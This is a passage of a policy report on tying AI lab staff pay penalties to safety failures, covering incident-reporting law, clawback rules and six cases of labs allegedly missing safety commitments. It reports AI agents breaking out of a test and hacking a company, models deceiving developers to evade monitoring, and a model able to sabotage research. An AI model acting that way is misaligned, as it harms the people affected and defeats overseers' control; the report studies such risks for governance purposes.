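A lab should probably keep its list open too, but give its committee less freedom to add to it, because staff may have most of their wealth in the lab's shares and no pay regulator will check how the committee uses its power. When the Swiss court upheld the Credit Suisse cuts, it gave some weight to the warnings in managers' pay plans. An engineer penalised for something no document mentioned would have had no such warning. A fair compromise is to let the committee act on an unlisted event only if it is as serious as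 the listed ones and a reasonable person in that job would have seen the danger.

Rules work best for listed events that a log or a date can confirm, such as a release before a test finished. Judging whether the test was any good requires a standard.

### Taking thresholds from the law

Laws on incident reporting can help a lab decide which incidents are serious enough. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The current text covers four kinds of event:

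- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

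This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

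These thresholds are too high for a pay policy. As Arnold and Llerena point out, three of the four kinds of event require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights would not qualify until the thief hurt someone with them. Amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to events that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, a state official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. If a lab had copied the definition into its pay policy, the policy's incident trigger would not have covered that case.

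California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which contains the law's protections for whistleblowers, defines the same term more broadly. It covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), not just the largest, and includes some property damage. New York's 2025 bill went further and covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the San Francisco Public Press reported. New York and Illinois now use California's reporting definition, but a lab can still adopt the earlier New York test. That test suits a pay policy better because the board wants to act on a near miss before somebody gets hurt.

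The European Union's definition is broader than California's. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into more detailed commitments that developers can choose to sign. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

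Signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and explain the chain of events and the root cause. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Under the code, they must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody was injured. A compensation committee could use these reports as evidence instead of reconstructing events from memory.

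The code also applies before anyone has proved what caused the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must report if a model is "reasonably suspected" of having seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. That is close to the British "reasonable evidence" test, and a lab could use similar wording to open a pay case. But a report should do no more than open a case. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. If the pay committee treated reports that way, staff would have good reason to delay them.

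### When the lab changes the policy first

A pay policy has to specify which version of each document applies, because a lab can avoid breaching one of its own requirements by deleting it, and the law may change as well. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to cover monitoring of new models during training and evaluation.

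The PRA Rulebook applies rule changes by performance year, so a bonus for a year that began before a change generally stays under the old rules. A lab should apply the pay terms in force when it made the grant, such as how much it can take back and for how long, but judge a decision by the safety requirements in force when staff made it. Suppose an engineer receives shares in 2027 and approves a release in March 2029, and the committee reviews the approval in 2030. The 2027 terms limit the penalty, and the March 2029 framework determines whether there was a breach.

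This works only if the lab keeps every version, including the internal test plans. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of a redacted document for five years, but a British bank can claw back pay for seven years.

Fixing the version of the framework that applies doesn't stop a lab from relaxing a safeguard the day before it releases a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days, which appears to let the company explain the change weeks after the release. The pay policy should therefore list improper weakening of the framework as a separate event that can cost the people who proposed or approved it their deferred pay.

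It is sometimes reasonable to weaken a safety rule. A test may have stopped measuring anything useful, or a filter may block harmless medical questions while missing dangerous ones. If the policy penalised every relaxation, staff would keep bad rules to protect their deferred pay. The committee should look at why and when the lab made the change. It should be suspicious if the launch team asked for the change after a model had failed the old requirement, or if nobody wrote down a safety reason at the time. Replacing a number with a vague word such as "appropriate" should also count as a relaxation.

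The lab can remove much of the temptation by applying a relaxed requirement only to models that begin testing after it publishes the change. This would sometimes hold back a model because of a rule everyone agrees is useless, so the board might allow exceptions with published reasons. The restriction doesn't help if the framework was weak from the start, and staff whose pay depends on the framework have a reason to keep it weak.

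### A model clause

The following clause is the author's draft. It doesn't come from any lab or regulator, and its time limit is only a suggestion. It lists which events open a case but doesn't say whether the committee must find fault before imposing a penalty.

1. The compensation committee must consider a pay penalty if it has reasonable evidence of any of these events:
   - (a) The company breached its safety framework.
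   - (b) Staff skipped a required evaluation, finished it after the decision it should have informed, or changed it in a way likely to understate what the model can do.
   - (c) A model caused serious harm or reached systems that its operators had not allowed it to reach, or someone stole its weights. An event counts even if nobody was hurt. Any incident that the company must by law report as a critical safety incident or a serious incident also counts.
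   - (d) Staff released a model, or used it inside the company, without the safeguards that the framework or the launch approval required.
   - (e) Someone hid or altered information about one of these events, or knew of one and did not tell the head of safety within two working days.
   - (f) Someone proposed or approved an improper weakening of the framework or of a test plan.
2. A weakening is improper if its main purpose was to let through a model that the earlier text would have stopped, or if nobody recorded a safety reason before it took effect.
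3. The committee must apply the framework, test plans and legal definitions in force at the time of the conduct. A relaxed requirement applies only to models whose testing begins after the company publishes the change, unless the board publishes its reasons for an exception.
4. The committee may act on an event outside this list if it is of similar seriousness and a reasonable person in the employee's job would have recognised the danger. It must give the employee its reasons in writing.
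5. A report to a regulator does not by itself show that any employee did wrong.

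## Testing the list against reported breaches of AI labs' own commitments

A board can look for weak points in a list of triggers by applying it to past events. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic of failing to keep safety promises, and Anthropic has also disclosed lapses of its own. In each case the board would first have to decide, without considering blame, whether the event on the list happened. It can ask whether a fair reader of the evidence would answer yes, answer no or call the matter disputed.

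Several of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to the labs' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's findings into labs that evade their rules, labs that ignore them and labs that change them. The group wants tougher outside standards, so a pay committee should treat its claims as one side's argument and check them. Checking them is fairly easy because much of the group's evidence comes from the labs' own documents.

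### Missed dates

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month, xAI published a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It published a more complete version only in August, six months after the deadline. xAI had promised in the draft to publish a revised version within three months, so it also missed a deadline that it alone had set.

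xAI's best defence is that it did publish something on time. This defence is weak, because nobody can learn from a document full of placeholders which risks the company would refuse to take. Outsiders don't know why the work took so long, but xAI missed the deadline whatever the reason, so this counts as a failure under the list.

Even so, the model clause in the previous section would not have covered this case. Its first trigger is a breach of the company's safety framework, and xAI's failure was not yet having a proper one. The clause should also cover any safety promise with a deadline that the company has made to a government or the public.

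In its finished framework, xAI undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. Both sides accepted the number but disagreed about which models it covered, so a numerical trigger also needs a defined scope.

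Google's 2025 case concerns a late report. In 2023 the company had joined other labs in promising the White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", including the results of safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, and published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Before the card came out, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August some 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

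The dates are not in doubt. People outside Google could use the model from the first day, so calling it "experimental" would be no defence under the access test proposed in the previous section. But the White House promise set no deadline, and a company could reasonably claim that a report three weeks after release still honours it, so whether Google broke the promise is disputed. Outsiders most need to know when Google finished testing the model for dangerous abilities. If it finished before 25 March, only the report was late. If it finished afterwards, it released the model without results that should have informed the decision, which is a separate and more serious trigger.

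The same question came up in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson told it that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

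A jump from 31% to 85% is a material increase on any ordinary reading, so the framework required new tests. Google says it ran some. A committee inside the company could quickly settle the matter by checking the date of the results and which model was tested, but outsiders have only two statements that are hard to reconcile.

Anthropic itself reported the oldest of the six cases. When it published the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late. It also thought the model might have performed slightly better on some tests if the testers had used standard techniques, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, explaining that it had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the model was still well short of the thresholds.

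The company committed to a schedule and admitted missing it, so the verdict is yes. Outsiders cannot check the claim that the risk was minimal, because they don't have the test logs or the scores the model would have reached with better technique. The second admission deserves more of a committee's attention than the first, because a weak test could mislead people about a model in a way that a three-day delay does not.

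Under the model clause, a three-day delay would require the committee to consider a pay penalty, which seems excessive. The clause could let the head of safety close a case with a written note if the lapse was minor, the lab found it itself, and it could not have affected any decision.

A more recent disclosure would not qualify for that treatment. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic revealed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, the company revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A board would need to know which users or requests the filters had missed, but if the safety framework required those filters, their absence is an event on the list, whether or not anyone exploited it.

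### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. That level covers models that could remove the bottlenecks that now limit large cyberattacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting serious software flaws. The model had crossed the company's warning thresholds on three sets of tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that it had reached the High level but couldn't rule that out.

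The company had prepared for criminals misusing the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and limiting some users' access. The dispute is about a different danger, misalignment, in which the model itself works against its developers, for example by hiding what it can do or sabotaging research. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes the safeguard in question as protection against misalignment when a lab uses a model widely inside the company.

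*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute. The Midas Project argued that the High rating made the misalignment safeguards compulsory and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy.

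OpenAI made one large concession in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. In a note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepted that it could suggest that every internal deployment at the High level needs the safeguards, whatever the model's autonomy. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in later versions.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, but only asynchronously, so it could review what a model had done but not stop it. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. Both sides therefore more or less agree on what was missing, and the case depends on whether the framework required it.

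If OpenAI's reading is right, somebody still has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. The company has no robust test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI itself said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

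The evidence on misalignment is also mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that this model rarely acted deceptively but was very good at sabotaging machine-learning work when told to.

OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. In cybersecurity, it assumed the model had reached the High level because it couldn't rule that out. It had no reliable test for autonomy either, but there it assumed the ability was absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had taken the same precaution for autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading of the framework.

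Several outside readers dispute that the text is unclear. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Nolan reported that the Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nobody with authority has ruled on the question. California's attorney general, who could seek penalties under SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026 experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put this safeguard in place, alongside a separate argument about its higher "Critical" threshold.

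The verdict is disputed, though the published evidence favours the Midas Project. An internal committee could learn more by looking for anything written before February 2026 that shows how staff understood the requirement. OpenAI's reading would look genuine if an old launch checklist already included long-range autonomy as a condition, but would look like an excuse if that condition first appeared in the week of the launch. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, which leaves both possibilities open.

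The case also shows a weakness in the model clause. One of its triggers is a release without the safeguards that "the framework or the launch approval required", so any ambiguity in the framework makes the pay policy ambiguous too. The written interpretation suggested in the previous section would help if the launch approval listed every safeguard attached to the model's risk level and gave the lab's reasons for deciding that any of them did not apply.

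### A public report milder than the private one

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors could develop models with dangerous abilities before it has protections ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at "double the rate of progress", compared both with the pace the company would expect and with the fastest extended pace it had seen before AI contributed much to the work. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects this speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly factor. In the policy's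 example, a baseline of 9 times a year becomes 81 times.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the nonprofit evaluator, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. From figures in that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. On the policy's example baseline, that would mean about 76-fold progress a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

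According to Brinsa, METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had put the figure at roughly two instead of below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

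Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its central estimate was below two in both versions, and the public report admitted some doubt. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic also let METR read the private version, which a company trying to conceal something would be unlikely to do.

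Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The August report also covers an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than anything Anthropic sells, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

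Full access would narrow the dispute but might not end it. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa notes that the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On the same example baseline, those factors would mean about a 17-fold or a 729-fold improvement a year. The estimate is so uncertain that nobody can say whether the true figure in July was 1.97 or 2.03.

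Later statements also don't settle whether Anthropic knew in August that it had met the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued in November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. On 10 November Anthropic announced in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace.

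Whether this case meets the concealment trigger is disputed. It would not if concealment meant only publishing a false number, because "not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate. But the company had written down a doubt that bore directly on the threshold, and its public statement was firmer. It is also hard to see how publishing the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" could have helped a competitor.

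As drafted, the clause might not cover such a case. It penalises people who hide information about a listed event, and a model crossing a capability threshold isn't listed. The clause should also cover a public safety statement that omits a known doubt likely to change a reader's conclusion. The lab would then need a way to correct honest mistakes without opening a pay case each time. It has some practice at this, because METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of the February report and published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public text.

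### A promise withdrawn in the open

Before 2026, Anthropic described its scaling policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most people took this to mean Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that language. It also turns some of the strictest protections, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

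Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also thought the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could force a halt. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

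The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also said that if the required safeguards were not ready in time, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which does not necessarily mean stopping.

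Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revised policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and had invited the commenter to hold the company to it. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not have kept. They also noted that the revision left the existing protections in place.

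A pay committee has to decide only whether Anthropic trained or released a model that its policy prohibited at the time. Gallagher treats Anthropic's change to that policy as the most important of the labs' failures, but does not name a model that broke the old rules, so the change does not count as a breach.

The model clause has a separate trigger for improper weakening of a framework. It applies if the main purpose was to let through a model that the earlier text would have stopped, or if nobody recorded a safety reason beforehand. Anthropic published its reasons with the change, so the second condition isn't met. The first depends on what the company expected in February of the models it was then building, and outsiders haven't seen those forecasts. They would be worth reading because the old policy required a written case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher,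 and the new one dropped that requirement a few months before METR found that AI had greatly accelerated the company's research. On the public record, though, the trigger still doesn't apply.

This case shows how easily a lab could satisfy the second test. Any company can write that it must keep up with less careful rivals to do safety research, and that argument would justify relaxing almost any rule. The clause should require a reason specific to the safeguard, such as evidence that it doesn't work or that something else gives the same protection.

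The board must also say which document it means by "safety framework". Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the scaling policy, which now contains the detailed promises but isn't legally binding. A pay policy that referred only to the legally required framework would miss most of those promises. The board would also have to keep the pay policy up to date, since Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between February and July 2026.

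### Facts and interpretation

Two of the six cases, xAI's deadline and Anthropic's late evaluations, depend on facts, and the answer in both is yes. The other four depend on interpretation; three are disputed and the answer in the fourth is no. Hidden evidence matters in several of them, especially the dispute over Anthropic's risk report, but more disclosure would not by itself settle what "release", "required" or "not yet" should mean. A committee that acted only on undisputed breaches would have penalised a late document and a three-day delay, but would not have penalised anyone in the cases about missing safeguards and accelerating research.

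| Case | Commitment | Did the event happen? | Turns on | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, safety framework (2025) | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | Facts | The reason for the delay |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Publish a report for each significant public release | Disputed | Interpretation: whether an experimental release counts, and how soon a report is due | The dates of the dangerous-capability tests |
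| Anthropic, late evaluations (2024) | Complete evaluations on schedule | Yes | Facts | Test logs, and scores with better technique |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability | Disputed | Interpretation: whether the duty also depends on long-range autonomy | Any earlier record of how staff read the rule |
| Anthropic, August risk report (2026) | Report on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress | Disputed | Interpretation: whether "not yet" was a fair summary of a doubtful estimate | Most of the evidence METR relied on |
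| Anthropic, revised scaling policy (2026) | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No | Interpretation: whether withdrawing a promise breaks it | Forecasts for the models then in development |

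## Choosing between fault-based and no-fault triggers

Once a board has established that a listed event happened, it has to decide whether a person must have been at fault to lose pay. British bank rules are mostly based on fault. American law has one rule that requires no fault and an older one that requires misconduct by somebody, though not necessarily by the person who pays.

### The American and British rules

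The older American rule is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It applies when a company has to restate its accounts, meaning publish corrected figures, "as a result of misconduct" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7243*). The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, along with any profit from selling its shares in that time. They owe this money even if they did nothing wrong themselves. A federal court in Texas accepted this reading in 2012 in *SEC v. Baker*, according to an article on vLex.

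Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce section 304, and it was slow to do so. Chan and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, attribute this to the SEC's limited resources and arguments over what "misconduct" means. Companies restated their accounts hundreds of times a year, but by September 2011 the SEC had succeeded in only five cases. The section is still law, and PolicyRisk's *§7243 Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits* notes that the SEC may exempt individuals from it.

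Congress dropped the misconduct requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC implemented the change through Rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022. Listed companies must have a written policy for recovering executive officers' incentive pay after a restatement, going back three completed financial years. The company recovers the pre-tax difference between what it paid and what it would have paid on the corrected figures (National Law Review). If an executive received a $1 million bonus but would have earned only $800,000 on the corrected profit, the executive owes $200,000, even if a junior accountant made the mistake. Cooley PubCo (2022) quotes the SEC's justification that the law aims to recover pay awarded in error, whether or not the officer contributed to the error.

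Under Rule 10D-1, executives give back money that they never earned under their own bonus formula. A lab can't use that justification for cutting pay without fault, because a safety failure produces no corrected figure for recalculating the bonus. The lab would be taking money the executive did earn, so it needs another reason, such as preventing the next failure.

Companies have recovered little under the rule so far. Ervine (2026), in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*, cites a survey by Mark Borges of the consultancy Compensia. He found 118 companies that had reported on whether they had to recover pay, and only 19 needed to. They had recovered $9.8 million in total, and the median was $193,000. A common explanation, given by about 53% of a sample of some 30 companies, is that the error didn't affect the figures on which the bonus depended (*Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*, 2025).

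Rule 10D-1 remains in force. In November 2026 the SEC proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executive pay, but the current disclosure requirements apply until it adopts a final rule (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

The British bank rules are also in force, and they mostly tie pay cuts to each person's responsibility. The exception is a material drop in financial performance, which can reduce unvested pay even if no one is to blame.

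American regulators have never finished a comparable rule for banks. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires six agencies to write joint rules against incentive pay that encourages excessive risk at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. Some of the agencies revived a 2016 proposal in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said the proposal could not advance without them (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The FDIC withdrew its support in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda that September (*Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025).

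| Rule | Event | Fault needed | Whose pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Restatement caused by misconduct | Yes, but not by the person who pays | Chief executive and chief financial officer | In force |
| SEC Rule 10D-1 | Restatement that lowers the incentive pay due | No | Executive officers | In force |
| British bank rules | Misbehaviour, material error or failed risk management; a financial downturn for malus only | Usually | Material risk takers | In force |
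| Dodd-Frank section 956 | Not settled | Not settled | Staff of larger financial institutions | No final rule |

### Strict liability and negligence

Lawyers face the same choice when they decide who should pay for accidents. Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause only if they took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, and reports growing support for applying strict liability to AI companies.

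The economist Steven Shavell compared no-fault and fault-based rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the simplest case, only the party that might cause the harm can prevent it. If that party spends *x* on care and then has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *L*, the best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. Strict liability, the no-fault rule, makes the party bear that whole sum, so it chooses the best level. Negligence, the fault-based rule, leads to the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly, because meeting the standard is cheaper than paying damages. But a party that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it engages in the risky activity too often.

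Suppose, with invented figures, that a model launch has a 6% chance of causing a $100 million incident, and that $1 million of testing would reduce this to 2%. The testing prevents $4 million of expected harm, so a lab would do it under either negligence or strict liability. If the launch would earn $2.5 million before testing, a lab under negligence goes ahead, because its only cost is the $1 million test. Under strict liability, it would also bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm, so it would cancel the launch. This is a good argument for no-fault penalties on executives who decide how many models to launch and how quickly, but a weak one for penalties on an engineer who only runs the tests.

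The argument also assumes that people can pay for the harm they cause, but lab staff could not. If the people responsible for the launch could lose at most $10 million in pay, and paid for the testing themselves, the test would cut their expected penalty from $600,000 to $200,000, and they would save money by skipping it. A $10 million penalty for skipping the test, whether or not an incident followed, would deter them if the board caught more than one skipped test in ten. A policy therefore shouldn't rely on penalties that apply only after harm occurs.

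### How much an incident reveals

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) deals with pay directly. An employer can't fully observe how carefully people work, so it bases pay partly on results, which also depend on luck. Holmström showed that pay should depend on an outcome only so far as the outcome reveals something about the employee's conduct that the employer's other evidence does not. For an employee who can be either careful or careless, and an employer that doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies this equation:

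1/*u′(s)* = *λ* + *μ*(1 − *q*/*p*)

Here *s* is the pay after a particular outcome, and *u′(s)* is how much the employee values one more dollar at that level of pay. The outcome has probability *p* if the employee was careful and *q* if not. The constants *λ* and *μ* are positive. If carelessness makes the outcome more likely, the bracket is negative and pay should be lower. If the outcome is equally likely either way, the bracket is zero and the outcome should not affect pay.

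To apply this to a lab, suppose that 20% of teams are careless, and that careless teams have an incident 6% of the time and careful teams 2%. Suppose also that investigators look at every incident, and that they find a skipped or weakened test at 70% of the careless teams and 10% of the careful ones. All these figures are invented. For 1,000 teams, the expected numbers are:

| | Careless teams | Careful teams | All teams |
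|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Teams with an incident | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Teams with an incident and a bad test | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10 |

An incident raises the chance that a team was careless from 20% to 43% (12 in 28), so a no-fault penalty would fall on a careful team more often than not. Most penalised teams would be careless only if careless teams had incidents more than four times as often as careful ones, and here they have them three times as often. The penalty would also miss the 188 careless teams that had no incident.

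The incident is still some evidence of carelessness, so on Holmström's result it should affect pay if the board has nothing better. But a lab normally has better evidence in its test plans and logs. If the board penalised only teams with a bad test, it would penalise ten teams instead of 28. Of those ten, 84% would be careless, though the board would let off between three and four other careless teams. When investigators find nothing wrong, the chance that the team was careless falls back to 20%, its level before the incident, and a penalty would punish bad luck. These figures assume that investigators judge a test as they would have before the incident, which hindsight bias makes difficult.

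### Why a board might still drop the fault requirement

Speed is one reason to choose a no-fault trigger. The Swiss government took two months to cut Credit Suisse's bonuses, while Wells Fargo's board took seven months to finish its inquiry and impose penalties.

A no-fault trigger avoids arguments about blame, which can be impossible to settle when many people share responsibility, as they did at Credit Suisse before Archegos collapsed. Executives may benefit from that confusion under a fault-based rule, because it is hard to blame them for a problem that nobody told them about. A no-fault trigger gives them less reason to stay ignorant, because they lose pay whether or not they knew.

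Executives can also reduce the risk for every team, including the careful teams that have incidents 2% of the time in the example above. If the chief executive halved every team's incident rate by paying for better test tools, the lab would expect 14 incidents instead of 28. Investigators who looked only for careless teams would not penalise an executive who refused to spend the money.

### What companies did after adopting clawbacks

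Rule 10D-1 provides some evidence that executives respond in this way. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies newly subject to the rule with those that already had clawback policies. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and released their earnings sooner, according to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). Schonberger cautioned that errors often take years to surface, so it is too early to know whether companies are making fewer.

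Investors seem to have thought the rule would do more good than harm. Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025) found in *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* that when the SEC first proposed it, shares in companies without clawbacks gained 0.6% more than expected.

There is evidence over a longer period on the policies that companies adopted voluntarily before the rule, most of which required misconduct. A 2012 study by Chan and colleagues followed non-financial companies from 2000 to 2009, of which 343 adopted clawbacks and 1,840 did not. Adopters later restated their earnings for 11.9% of the years before adoption and 1.3% of the years after. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared it with the change at the other companies and estimated that clawbacks reduced the chance of a restatement by about eight percentage points. The estimate was six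 points when they matched each adopter with a similar company.

These results suggest that a fault-based clawback can prevent errors. But a restatement is an error that the company has admitted, and executives who might lose pay have a reason not to admit one. The finance scholar Diane Denis raised this objection and added that auditors might search less thoroughly once a company has a clawback. Audit fees fell after companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily, though they rose under the mandatory rule.

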